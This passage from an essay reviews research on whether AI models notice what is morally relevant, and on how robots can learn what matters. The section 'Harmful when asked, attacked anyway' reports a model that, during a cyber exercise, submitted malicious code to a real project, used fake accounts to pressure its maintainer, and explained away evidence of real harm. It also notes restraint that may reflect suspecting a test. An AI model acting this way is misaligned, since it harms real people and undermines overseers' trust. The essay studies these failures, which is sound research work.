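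- They rely on readers to assume that a story mentions things for a reason.

A test story about the coffee robot might offer a choice between a quick route that endangers a sleeping child and a slower, safe one. A model could easily choose the safe route but still fail to notice the child in a description of the real room, where he appears only as a shape under a blanket, listed between the rug and a charging cable.

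### Tidy stories and cluttered ones

To find out how much this help matters, Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments. The first used 12 published stories, such as one about a reviewer deciding whether to criticise a product that is "potentially harmful to users" or stay silent to please the company. The second used 12 new stories based on true-to-life narratives from an unpublished collection. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove loaded words and add irrelevant details.

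In one of the new stories, Ethan volunteers for a cat rescue and visits a family that might take a cat. The day is warm, a train passes and dogs bark. Boxes and bags cover the floor. Three young children, all thin and in clothes with holes, try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and describes what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to mention it to anyone else. What else should he do? The children may be neglected, but this is never stated in the story.

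Six models and members of the public answered the questions. Each respondent named up to five morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, recommended an action and listed what else they would want to know. In each experiment, nearly 600 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each of these parts. Kilov and colleagues turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which is also used to train reward models, and set the public's score to zero.

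Four of the six models beat the public at finding the relevant features in the published stories, and none did worse. On the new stories, none did better than the public and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell furthest, from +0.14 to −0.35, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means its answers would beat the public's 53% of the time on the published stories and 41% on the new ones. DeepSeek V3 fell from 54% to 47%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did worse than the public at weighting the features in the new stories, but no model did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

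The fall is modest, and clutter may not explain all of it. The new stories were unfamiliar, whereas models may have read the published ones in pretraining. The published stories included the Heinz dilemma, about a man who cannot afford the drug that would save his wife, which psychologists have discussed for decades. The scores are also relative to the public's answers in the same experiment, so a model's score could fall because the public did better on the new stories. The researchers picked the best public answer for each story, so those answers weren't typical.

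Professional philosophers took part in the second experiment and did no better than the public. Perhaps training in ethics doesn't help people notice what is morally relevant, or perhaps the judges couldn't recognise when it did.

### An unpleasant encounter before the verdict

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added an unrelated passage before the test questions without changing the questions. In a pleasant passage, you picnic under a linden tree with your partner. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a railway station. In a neutral one, you brush out a stiff hairdo after a party. The method comes from psychology experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls seemed to make people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower seemed to make them less helpful, though critics dispute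 such findings.

Shaw and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and the much larger GPT-4.1, measuring the probability each model gave to each possible verdict. The biggest change came when Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, judged 500 everyday situations as good, acceptable or wrong. Its average probability for "wrong" rose from 51% with no passage to 99.7% after an unpleasant one. GPT-4.1's rose from 55% to 87%.

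The models were much more consistent when one of two actions was clearly right, such as helping a hit-and-run victim instead of ignoring them. The table shows the average probability of choosing the right action.

| Model | No passage | Neutral passage | Unpleasant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 96% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 98% | 99% | 95% |
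| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 99.7% | 98.6% |

Only Llama changed much, and a neutral passage alone caused most of the change. Llama seems to have trouble with irrelevant text in general, and somewhat more trouble when the text has an unpleasant mood.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made two of the small ones more sensitive to it. Letting Qwen3 reason before it answered also made little difference. In one case it reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood after an earlier experience with a roommate. It was apparently predicting what somebody in that mood would do, and the question's wording, "Which of the following would you do?", encourages that. If so, some of these shifts happen because the models misunderstand the task, not because they can't tell what is morally relevant.

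### The same list from a noisier story

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. Their test compares each model with itself, which avoids the need for human judges, who are expensive and increasingly paste in answers from chatbots, or an AI judge, which would itself need the ability under test. If they add an irrelevant detail to a story, a sensitive model should still name the same morally relevant features.

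The researchers used GPT-5.4 to write 1,000 stories about family, work, institutions and outsiders. In one, the Patel family gathers every New Year to divide up the care of its older members. Anika wants to pay an agency instead, partly because the tradition "pressures the same women to take on unpaid work". The researchers then added three kinds of noise: the emotional passages from Shaw and colleagues, an unrelated conversation with a chatbot, or irrelevant details within the story. In the Patel story, these details include a clock ticking and chairs creaking in the living room, and a spoon tapping a glass in the kitchen.

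Eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, listed all the morally relevant features they could find, three times for each version. The scoring worked as follows:

1. Combine the three lists for each version and remove duplicates.
2. Use another model to turn each feature into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. For each feature from one version, find the closest match in the other version and record how similar the two are, with 1 the highest possible score.
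4. Average these similarities.

The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. To set a floor for each model, the researchers compared lists from unrelated stories, which scored between 0.57 and 0.69. These models all scored well above their floors with every kind of noise. A far weaker model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, scored near or below its floor in several conditions, so the test can detect failure.

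But an average can hide an important omission. Suppose a model names five features of the living room, and after the researchers add noise it names four of them again, each with a similarity of 0.9, but leaves out the child. The closest remaining match for "a sleeping child could be burned" might be "the owner wants her coffee hot", with a similarity of 0.6. The average is then (4 × 0.9 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.84, near the top of the range that the models achieved. Besides a floor, it would help to have a ceiling, such as the average similarity between two sets of lists from the same clean story. If that were 0.85, the noise would have hardly lowered the scores, and if it were 0.95, the noise would have lowered them quite a lot.

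Combining three lists also makes the models look more dependable than they would be in use, because the coffee robot acts on only one plan. A model that mentions the child only half the time will mention him in at least one of three lists seven times out of eight.

In 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise, the noise did change how many features the models listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models were mostly dividing up the same content differently, but they accept that their measure could be too coarse to detect a real change. They also point out that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time. For the same reason, overlooking the child in both versions would not lower a model's score.

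### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | What they had to produce | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues, 2025 | Six, from 2024 and early 2025 | Up to five features | The public's answers |
| Shaw and colleagues, 2026 | Three small ones and GPT-4.1 | A verdict | The same model's verdict without the passage |
| Kilov and colleagues, 2026 | Eight, from 2026 | Every feature they could find | The same model's list for the clean story |

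Newer models may be better at this, although GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 already did about as well as the public on the cluttered stories in 2025. Size may matter too, though Shaw and colleagues found only a weak tendency for larger models to be steadier. To separate the effect of the models from that of the tests, someone would have to give Claude 3.7 Sonnet the 2026 test or Claude Opus 4.6 the 2025 one.

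A model can also change its verdict while naming the same features, because the verdict depends on how much weight each feature gets. Shaw and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked models to judge 250 posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly, and to explain each judgement. The passages moved the probability of some verdicts by as much as 28 points, but the moral concerns in the explanations did not vary significantly. However, the program that identified these concerns sorted them into only five broad kinds, such as care and fairness. One study's finding that verdicts are unstable could therefore be accurate even if the other is right that the lists of features are stable.

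The instructions also matter. When a model can name only five features, an irrelevant one takes the place of a relevant one. The 2026 test had no limit, so a model could list the ticking clock and still list everything else.

The 2026 stories also kept more of the writers' cues about what was morally relevant. The new stories in 2025 had lost their morally loaded words. In 2026, the researchers chose stories partly for how strongly their vocabulary signalled a moral theme, then added details without changing the original wording. The Patel story, for example, ends with the question of whether "loyalty sometimes means revising inherited roles", which states the dilemma no matter how many irrelevant details surround it. The 2026 result is therefore good evidence that current models aren't easily distracted from features that a story names, but much weaker evidence that they would notice a reason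 for concern about the children in Ethan's visit.

### Telling the model to look

In both of their studies, Kilov and colleagues asked the models for morally relevant features, which implied that the story contained some and made finding them the task. Shaw and colleagues didn't ask for features, but they did ask for a judgement or a choice between two actions, so their prompts also showed that there was something to decide. The coffee robot gets no such cue, because its owner asks only for coffee.

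A list of features may not show what an answer depends on, either. In a 2026 roadmap in *Nature* for testing language models, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the considerations that matter). A model could perform well by imitating moral reasoning in its training data. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend cases that look like a familiar problem but differ in substance. For example, a man might donate sperm so that his son can have a child. A model might sensibly ask what it would mean for the child's grandfather to also be the biological father. If it objects that this is incest, it has reacted to a superficial resemblance.

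Such cases could catch the generic lists that pass the 2026 test. Kilov and colleagues check that the answer stays the same when morally irrelevant details change, and a further test could check that it changes when a relevant detail does. In the living room, the child could be replaced with a large doll under the same blanket, or the hot coffee with iced. A model that still warned about burns would be responding to how the scene looks.

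Kilov and colleagues say that their results, which come from models analysing cases in text, cannot be extended to moral competence in practice. To assess that competence, researchers have to watch models do something other than answer moral questions.

### Harmful when asked, attacked anyway

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine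 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so perhaps it honestly took them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with better information:

1. On a long task, the model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and that the internet was real.
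2. They had the model continue the task from the edited summary, while a program with no internet access imitated the responses of the outside world.
3. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

It took about four additions, on average, before the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 runs out of 25.

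An explicit prohibition therefore stopped most of the attacks, but giving only the facts that justified it stopped none. A household robot that behaved this way would obey an order to keep coffee away from the sofa, but would still bring coffee there if it learned only that a child was asleep on it. Someone else would have to notice that the sleeping child was morally relevant and give the order.

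Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three models, Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested, which generally leads models to hold back. If so, its restraint may have had more to do with the test than with the maintainer.

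### Overlooked or explained away?

A model that attacks may never think about the maintainer, or may do so and attack anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that, depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack also included some thought about harm to real people or systems. This is closer to a measure of unprompted noticing than asking models for features, since the models' task was to find the data, not to assess the ethics of finding it. The figures probably understate how often models thought about harm, because they leave out runs in which a model considered the harm and gave up the attack altogether, and because a model may take something into account without writing it down.

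Models that did consider the harm often found reasons to dismiss it. Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI. But a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it doesn't support one explanation over the other. Similarly, a detour that avoided both the laptop and the child could not show which of them the owner cared about.

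The researchers asked each model whether the maintainer was real and counted how often 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument appeared. Every model used some of them, and Mythos 5 used them most. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would permit the attack. Simple carelessness would presumably have produced some mistakes in the other direction. Anthropic found a similar bias when it investigated four other incidents, in which Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

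This differs from the failure in the cluttered stories. Pointing out the thin children in Ethan's story might help a model that overlooks them. Järviniemi and colleagues did the equivalent for Mythos 5 by stating in its own summary that the maintainer was real, but this made no difference to the attacks. That suggests the model gave the information too little weight, or that its pursuit of the task distorted how it interpreted the information. The small model also had the relevant information when it judged that Dana should report the true waiting time and then entered a false one in her place.

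Attention could still be part of the explanation. A direct question about the maintainer gives the model nothing else to attend to, whereas a summary written midway through a hard task also contains passwords, addresses and half-finished plans. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they would need details of that training to check this. A simpler experiment would interrupt the model just before the attack, ask whether the next step would hurt a real person, and then let the same copy continue. If it stopped, the question would have supplied the missing attention. If it answered yes and attacked anyway, inattention could not be the reason.

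## How can a learner be taught what matters?

The coffee robot's owner usually knows why she takes the long way round. Neither her detours nor someone's comparisons of written plans reveal the reason, so a robot that learns from either has to guess. She could instead teach it what to attend to by showing it, telling it or answering its questions.

### Showing the feature instead of the task

Suppose the robot's sensors record where the child is, but its list of features contains only length and the laptop. The owner could put an empty mug in its gripper, hold the arm directly above a doll on the sofa, and draw it slowly away to a distance she is comfortable with. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) calls such a movement a feature trace. The trace starts where the feature is strongest and ends where it is absent, and the robot assumes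 the feature weakens steadily in between.

People are bad at putting numbers on such things, but a trace provides many comparisons without requiring any numbers from them. In a trace of 31 positions, each position should score higher than all the later ones, which gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns a score for every position from these pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula, just as a reward model learns from judges' choices.

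The order within each trace can't show how one trace compares with another, so training also pushes the starts of all the traces towards the same high score and the ends towards the same low score. Ten traces of this length provide 4,650 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs of positions that should score the same.

After this lesson, the robot can measure how close the mug is to the child, but it hasn't yet learned how much that closeness matters to the owner. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the robot asks for traces when its existing features don't explain a person's correction well. Once it has learned the new feature, it uses that same correction to set the feature's weight.

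Teaching what matters separately from how much it matters helps because a demonstration has to teach both at once. Traces also cover positions that no sensible demonstration includes, such as a mug right above a laptop. The robot that learned to carry a spoon past a person's face and behind the head had no such data. A few traces that brought the spoon to the mouth from behind would probably have taught it that distance counts in every direction.

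On a real robot arm, experts needed only about four traces to teach distance from a table or from a laptop. When the robot lacked one feature that mattered, it learned a more accurate reward function from traces than a neural network did from full demonstrations, at every amount of data that Bobu and colleagues tried. Twelve novices with technical backgrounds then taught features in a simulator by dragging the arm with a mouse. Their features were noisier, but when the robot lacked only one feature, it still did better with a novice's traces than the network did with an expert's demonstrations. This advantage disappeared when the robot had to learn all its features from novices.

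A robot can still learn the wrong thing from a lesson about a single feature. When the arm moves away from the laptop, its joints also turn, and a network that received both positions and orientations picked up accidental patterns between them. Bobu and colleagues had to train it on only positions or only orientations, depending on the feature. They also assumed that the robot already knew where every object was. Traces can therefore add a missing child to the robot's representation only if its sensors detect the child.

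### Saying what decided the choice

A judge who compares two written plans can say what decided her choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people for this explanation and for their preferences on individual features. They also treat what people leave out as information. If someone explains a choice between two mushrooms by their colour and shape, weight presumably didn't influence the choice.

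Suppose the judge who chose the detour explains that it keeps the coffee away from the child. The plans also differed in length and courtesy, but she didn't mention either. A program can therefore swap those features between the plans and keep her verdict the same.

| Preferred plan | Rejected plan | Where the comparison comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Detour, long, polite | Past the child, short, curt | The judge |
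| Detour, short, polite | Past the child, long, curt | Swapping length |
| Detour, long, curt | Past the child, short, polite | Swapping courtesy |
| Detour, short, curt | Past the child, long, polite | Swapping both |

A reward model that has only learned to score long, polite answers highly gets the last row wrong, so training on these four comparisons moves it towards the child. If the judge leaves out k features, the program can generate up to 2^k − 1 new comparisons. For example, if a mushroom has six features and the judge mentions only one, the program can generate up to 31.

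In simulations, Peng and colleagues' method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary training to learn a forager's preferences, and it helped most when few features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 read real people's descriptions of what they wanted and listed the features that mattered.

Thirty-six people then each answered one of three kinds of question, with 12 people per kind. Those who explained their choices in words were not significantly slower or more frustrated than those who only picked the better mushroom, though groups this small could hide a moderate difference. People who had to compare every feature separately took longer and found it harder.

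However, the researchers had assigned the participants' preferences. Each participant received a table of every feature's value and learned to calculate a mushroom's score from it. The study therefore shows that people can report features they have just read about, but not that they can tell what influenced their own choices. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their work, where volunteers taught only features that the researchers had described to them.

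It is also risky to assume that the judge doesn't care about a feature she doesn't mention. Suppose the mug had a lid in the detour plan but not in the direct plan, and the judge again mentions only the child. The program will then create a comparison in which an open mug on the detour beats a lidded mug carried past the child, and she may well disagree. The lid matters mostly when the child is near, but the method assumes that each feature contributes to the total separately. Peng and colleagues reduce the risk by swapping only the values that appeared in that pair, without concluding that the feature never matters.

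A more cautious learner could treat silence as evidence that varies in strength. Suppose a judge who cares about lids would mention a lid 60% of the time, and a judge who doesn't care never would. If the learner starts at even odds, one silence lowers the probability that she cares to 29%, and five silences lower it to 1%. But if she overlooked the lid every time, the learner can't infer anything from her silence. As with Alice and the bakery, the learner needs to know what she noticed.

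### Asking about whatever varied

A robot can look for signs of what its teacher overlooked. If she keeps the mug at almost the same height in ten demonstrations, but its distance from the laptop varies from 5 to 60 centimetres, she was probably controlling the height and not the distance. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use this clue to choose the robot's questions in *Robots That Know What to Ask*.

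The clue doesn't show whether she is indifferent to the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it. Merker and colleagues give each feature f its own β, for how much care the teacher takes over it, as well as its weight w:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁f₁ + β₂w₂f₂ + …)

Care and weight appear only as a product, so a feature she values highly but isn't thinking about (w = 5, β = 0) affects her behaviour no more than one she doesn't value (w = 0, β = 1).

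Suppose the laptop is in the living room but the child is not. If the owner minds the laptop by 5 points but has forgotten about it, she takes the two-metre detour 12% of the time, the same as if she didn't mind it. The robot then tells her that it is unsure how to handle the laptop and asks her to demonstrate again. Reminded of the laptop, she takes the detour 95% of the time if she minds it and 12% if she doesn't, so a single detour is now about eight times as likely if she minds it.

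Merker and colleagues' robot does this in four steps:

1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, and compare this with simulated demonstrations that do or don't control the feature.
2. Find the set of features that the teacher most probably neglected.
3. Name those features and ask for new demonstrations.
4. Learn from all the demonstrations, relying mainly on the new ones for the named features and on the old ones for the rest.

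In a test of the idea, 12 people guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug. Before asking for new demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed what it had learned so far, or named a feature it was unsure of. The researchers scored the resulting behaviour from 0 (the worst available path) to 1 (the best). The average score rose by 0.021 when the robot named a feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed what it had learned. People who watched the robot's attempt often misjudged which feature needed work.

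The gain was small and depended on the fourth step. When the researchers pooled old and new demonstrations without distinguishing them, naming the feature no longer helped, and the score fell by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant. Naming a feature may therefore help mainly because the robot then knows what its teacher is attending to, and less because she gives better demonstrations. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test what happens when a robot asks people about the wrong one.

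When the robot directed participants' attention to one feature by naming it, they handled the others less consistently. An owner whose robot asks about the laptop may take more care around the laptop and less around the child. The fourth step allows for this by using her earlier demonstrations to learn about the child, which works only if she was thinking about the child when she gave them.

The method starts with a list of possible features, which must be short because the number of sets to consider doubles with each feature. Merker and colleagues had GPT-5.2 pick out the features that a typical person would consider necessary for doing the task safely and well. In a simulation with eight features, this removed the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. The robot is relying on what the language model learned from people's writing about which features matter, and such a model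 would almost certainly keep a sleeping child on the list. But the model can keep only features that somebody has already listed, and it may drop one that matters to the robot's owner and hardly anyone else.

### Asking people what they look for

Many values are harder to name than distance from a laptop, and people who use the same word for a value may mean different things by it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to address this by defining values in terms of attention. They use the term "attentional policy" for each thing a person pays attention to when making a choice. They define a value as a set of these policies that the person often uses together and sees as part of living well, not just as a means to an end.

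Someone choosing a restaurant for reconnecting with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second check reflects a value. Two people who both value honesty may look for different things, one for ways her words could be misread and the other for the limits of her own evidence.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried their method on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If a participant gave a slogan, GPT-4 could ask about a time they had faced a similar choice, or about someone they admired and what that person would pay attention to.

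GPT-4 turned each interview into a card listing what the person attends to, and the person could edit the card. About 97% of participants got a card, including some who started with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". One card has the chatbot look for people in the girl's life who have more experience and could give her perspective. Another has it look for ways to help her make her own choice without imposing an agenda. A chatbot could do both in one answer, but if it were given only "pro-life" and "pro-choice", it would have to pick a side.

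To find out how the cards relate to each other, Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories about people who moved from one value to another, and asked participants whether each person had become wiser. They count a new value as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that situation. This might be because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it against something else that matters.

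Where most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a moral graph, contained 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method best known for ranking web pages. It passes support along the arrows, so if participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, their support for A also counts towards D.

About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and about as many thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among people who said they had considered or had an abortion. It rose in the ranking as more judgements came in, but fell slightly when the researchers only counted votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the process can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance, though it is only one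 case.

The cards may not describe what people really attend to. Participants endorsed them, but Huang and colleagues found that people's accounts of their values can differ from their behaviour. GPT-4 may also have influenced the answers, since it wrote the cards and the stories and was instructed to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, a later paper by an overlapping group, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) warn that long conversations with an AI make it hard to distinguish what users believe from suggestions they merely accept, a warning that also applies to these interviews.

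When participants saw cards written for their own question mixed with cards written for other questions, they chose both kinds equally often, about 38% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards generalise to new situations, but the cards could also be so general that they suit almost anything, like a model's generic list of moral concerns.

### Correcting with a reason

A robot's owner is more likely to shout "Not that way, the baby's asleep!" than to sit through a 15-minute interview about coffee. From that correction, the robot can learn both what it should have done and why.

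Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, propose a design for learning from corrections like this. Their example is a simple simulated world in which an agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It would knock anyone standing on the bridge into the water, and people who have fallen in will drown without help. When the agent does something wrong, a "moral judge", who can be a person or a program, tells it what it should have done and for what reason. The agent uses these corrections to build up rules and an order of priority among them:

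- If someone is on the bridge, wait.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.
- If it is impossible to do both, the rescue comes first.

The agent works out which rules apply and which take priority, and a filter removes every action that conflicts with the resulting rules. The agent then uses reinforcement learning to choose among the remaining actions.

If the robot received the owner's shout only as a penalty, it would still have to work out whether she objected to the child, the rug or the mug. Giving the robot her reason removes that uncertainty. The design also handles exceptions without discarding the rule. If the owner is choking and needs water, a rule with higher priority can send the robot straight past the sofa, and the rule about the child applies again afterwards. This resembles Herman's suggestion that people treat causing pain as a reason to stop until they know more.

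Groff and Symons objected that a machine would need one set of examples to learn how to rank its values, another to learn when to apply that ranking, and so on. Baum and colleagues' judge can instead settle conflicts as they arise. But until the judge has ruled on a conflict, the agent may find several incompatible sets of obligations equally acceptable, in which case it picks one at random. A random pick might be acceptable when the choice is between two packages, but not when it is between two people in the water.

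The design's agent receives the morally relevant facts as labels, such as "someone is drowning", but recognising such facts is the hardest part for the coffee robot. The robot must already be able to recognise a sleeping child before its owner's shout can teach it that the child matters. Baum and colleagues left testing the design to later work.

A reason can also be too narrow or too broad. "The baby's asleep" might apply to cold drinks, since the robot's motors could wake the child, but it doesn't apply when the child is awake. If the owner adds that the child could get burned, the robot has a reason to protect a child who is awake, and the cat, and to stop taking precautions with iced coffee. A more general reason covers more cases, but the robot needs more knowledge about burns to apply it.

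Language models already know a lot about burns, so they may learn more from reasons than Baum and colleagues' agent could. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from being tempted to misbehave. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved test scores, but not results on separate audits. One explanation is that a model can learn the right action in familiar cases without learning what makes it right, while good advice has to explain what is at stake. The two sets of training data differed in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that the reasons caused the difference.

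### Does the teacher have to know already?

All these methods seem to depend on somebody who already knows what matters. The owner has to know where to start a trace, the judge has to name the child, and Merker and colleagues have to supply the list of features. Edelman and colleagues make a similar point about learning from comparisons. A researcher can't ask someone to make every possible comparison, and they argue that choosing a few takes a theory of what values are. To find out whether someone has integrity, a researcher might ask about keeping a promise under pressure or telling a truth that hurts, but they would have to understand integrity already to think of those questions.

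In the living room, too, the robot could ask the owner whether she would still go round if the mug had a lid, to find out whether she is worried about burning the child or waking him. It would think to ask this only if it had already thought of both dangers.

This is a good objection to the idea that a teacher could start with no sense of what matters, but no single person has to know everything in advance. Someone who gives a feature trace after correcting the robot only needs to know what she was trying to correct. The robot has to detect that its features don't explain her correction, but it doesn't have to identify the missing feature. With Merker and colleagues' method, the robot proposes the feature and the owner only has to recognise that it matters, which is much easier than listing everything she cares about. The seaweed farmers could also act on pod size once somebody pointed it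 out.

Edelman and colleagues also think a theory of values can leave mostly open what people should value. They compare it to a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but not what anyone should say. An interviewer with such a theory would know to ask what a person looks for when making a choice, and whether it matters to her for its own sake, without having decided that children or promises are important. The interviewer would still need some idea of which choices to ask about, which the researchers supplied in the trial by picking three contentious questions.

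Sharing the work fails when nobody involved thinks of the feature. If the child is under a blanket and the owner mistakes him for laundry, she will not correct the robot's route, and a robot with no feature for children will not ask. Someone else, such as another parent or the child himself, would have to speak up.

### What a list leaves out

Teaching can also make a learner less likely to notice what the teacher left out. Peng and colleagues' program generates training data in which the features that a judge didn't mention make no difference. If a robot has learned about the laptop, the child and the angle of the cup, it has no rule about the puppy its owner later brings home. Tsu's example of the yellow shoelaces suggests that a longer list of features would not solve this.

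A learner could give unmentioned features uncertain weights instead of zero, and ask about them when they might change its decision. Milli and colleagues found that including too many features does less harm than including too few, which supports this approach. But every extra feature gives the robot another possible explanation for each detour, and Bobu and colleagues' networks did worse when they received more inputs than the lesson needed. The owner will also lose patience if the robot keeps asking about features such as the rug.

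The robot could choose its questions by how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the owner cares about the rug and a 2% chance that she cares about the puppy, and that wrongly ignoring the rug would do 1 point of damage and wrongly ignoring the puppy would do 500. The expected losses from ignoring them are 0.02 and 10 points. If each question annoys her by half a point, the robot should ask about the puppy but not the rug. To work this out, the robot must already have a rough idea of how bad it is to scald a puppy, even though she has told it nothing about puppies.
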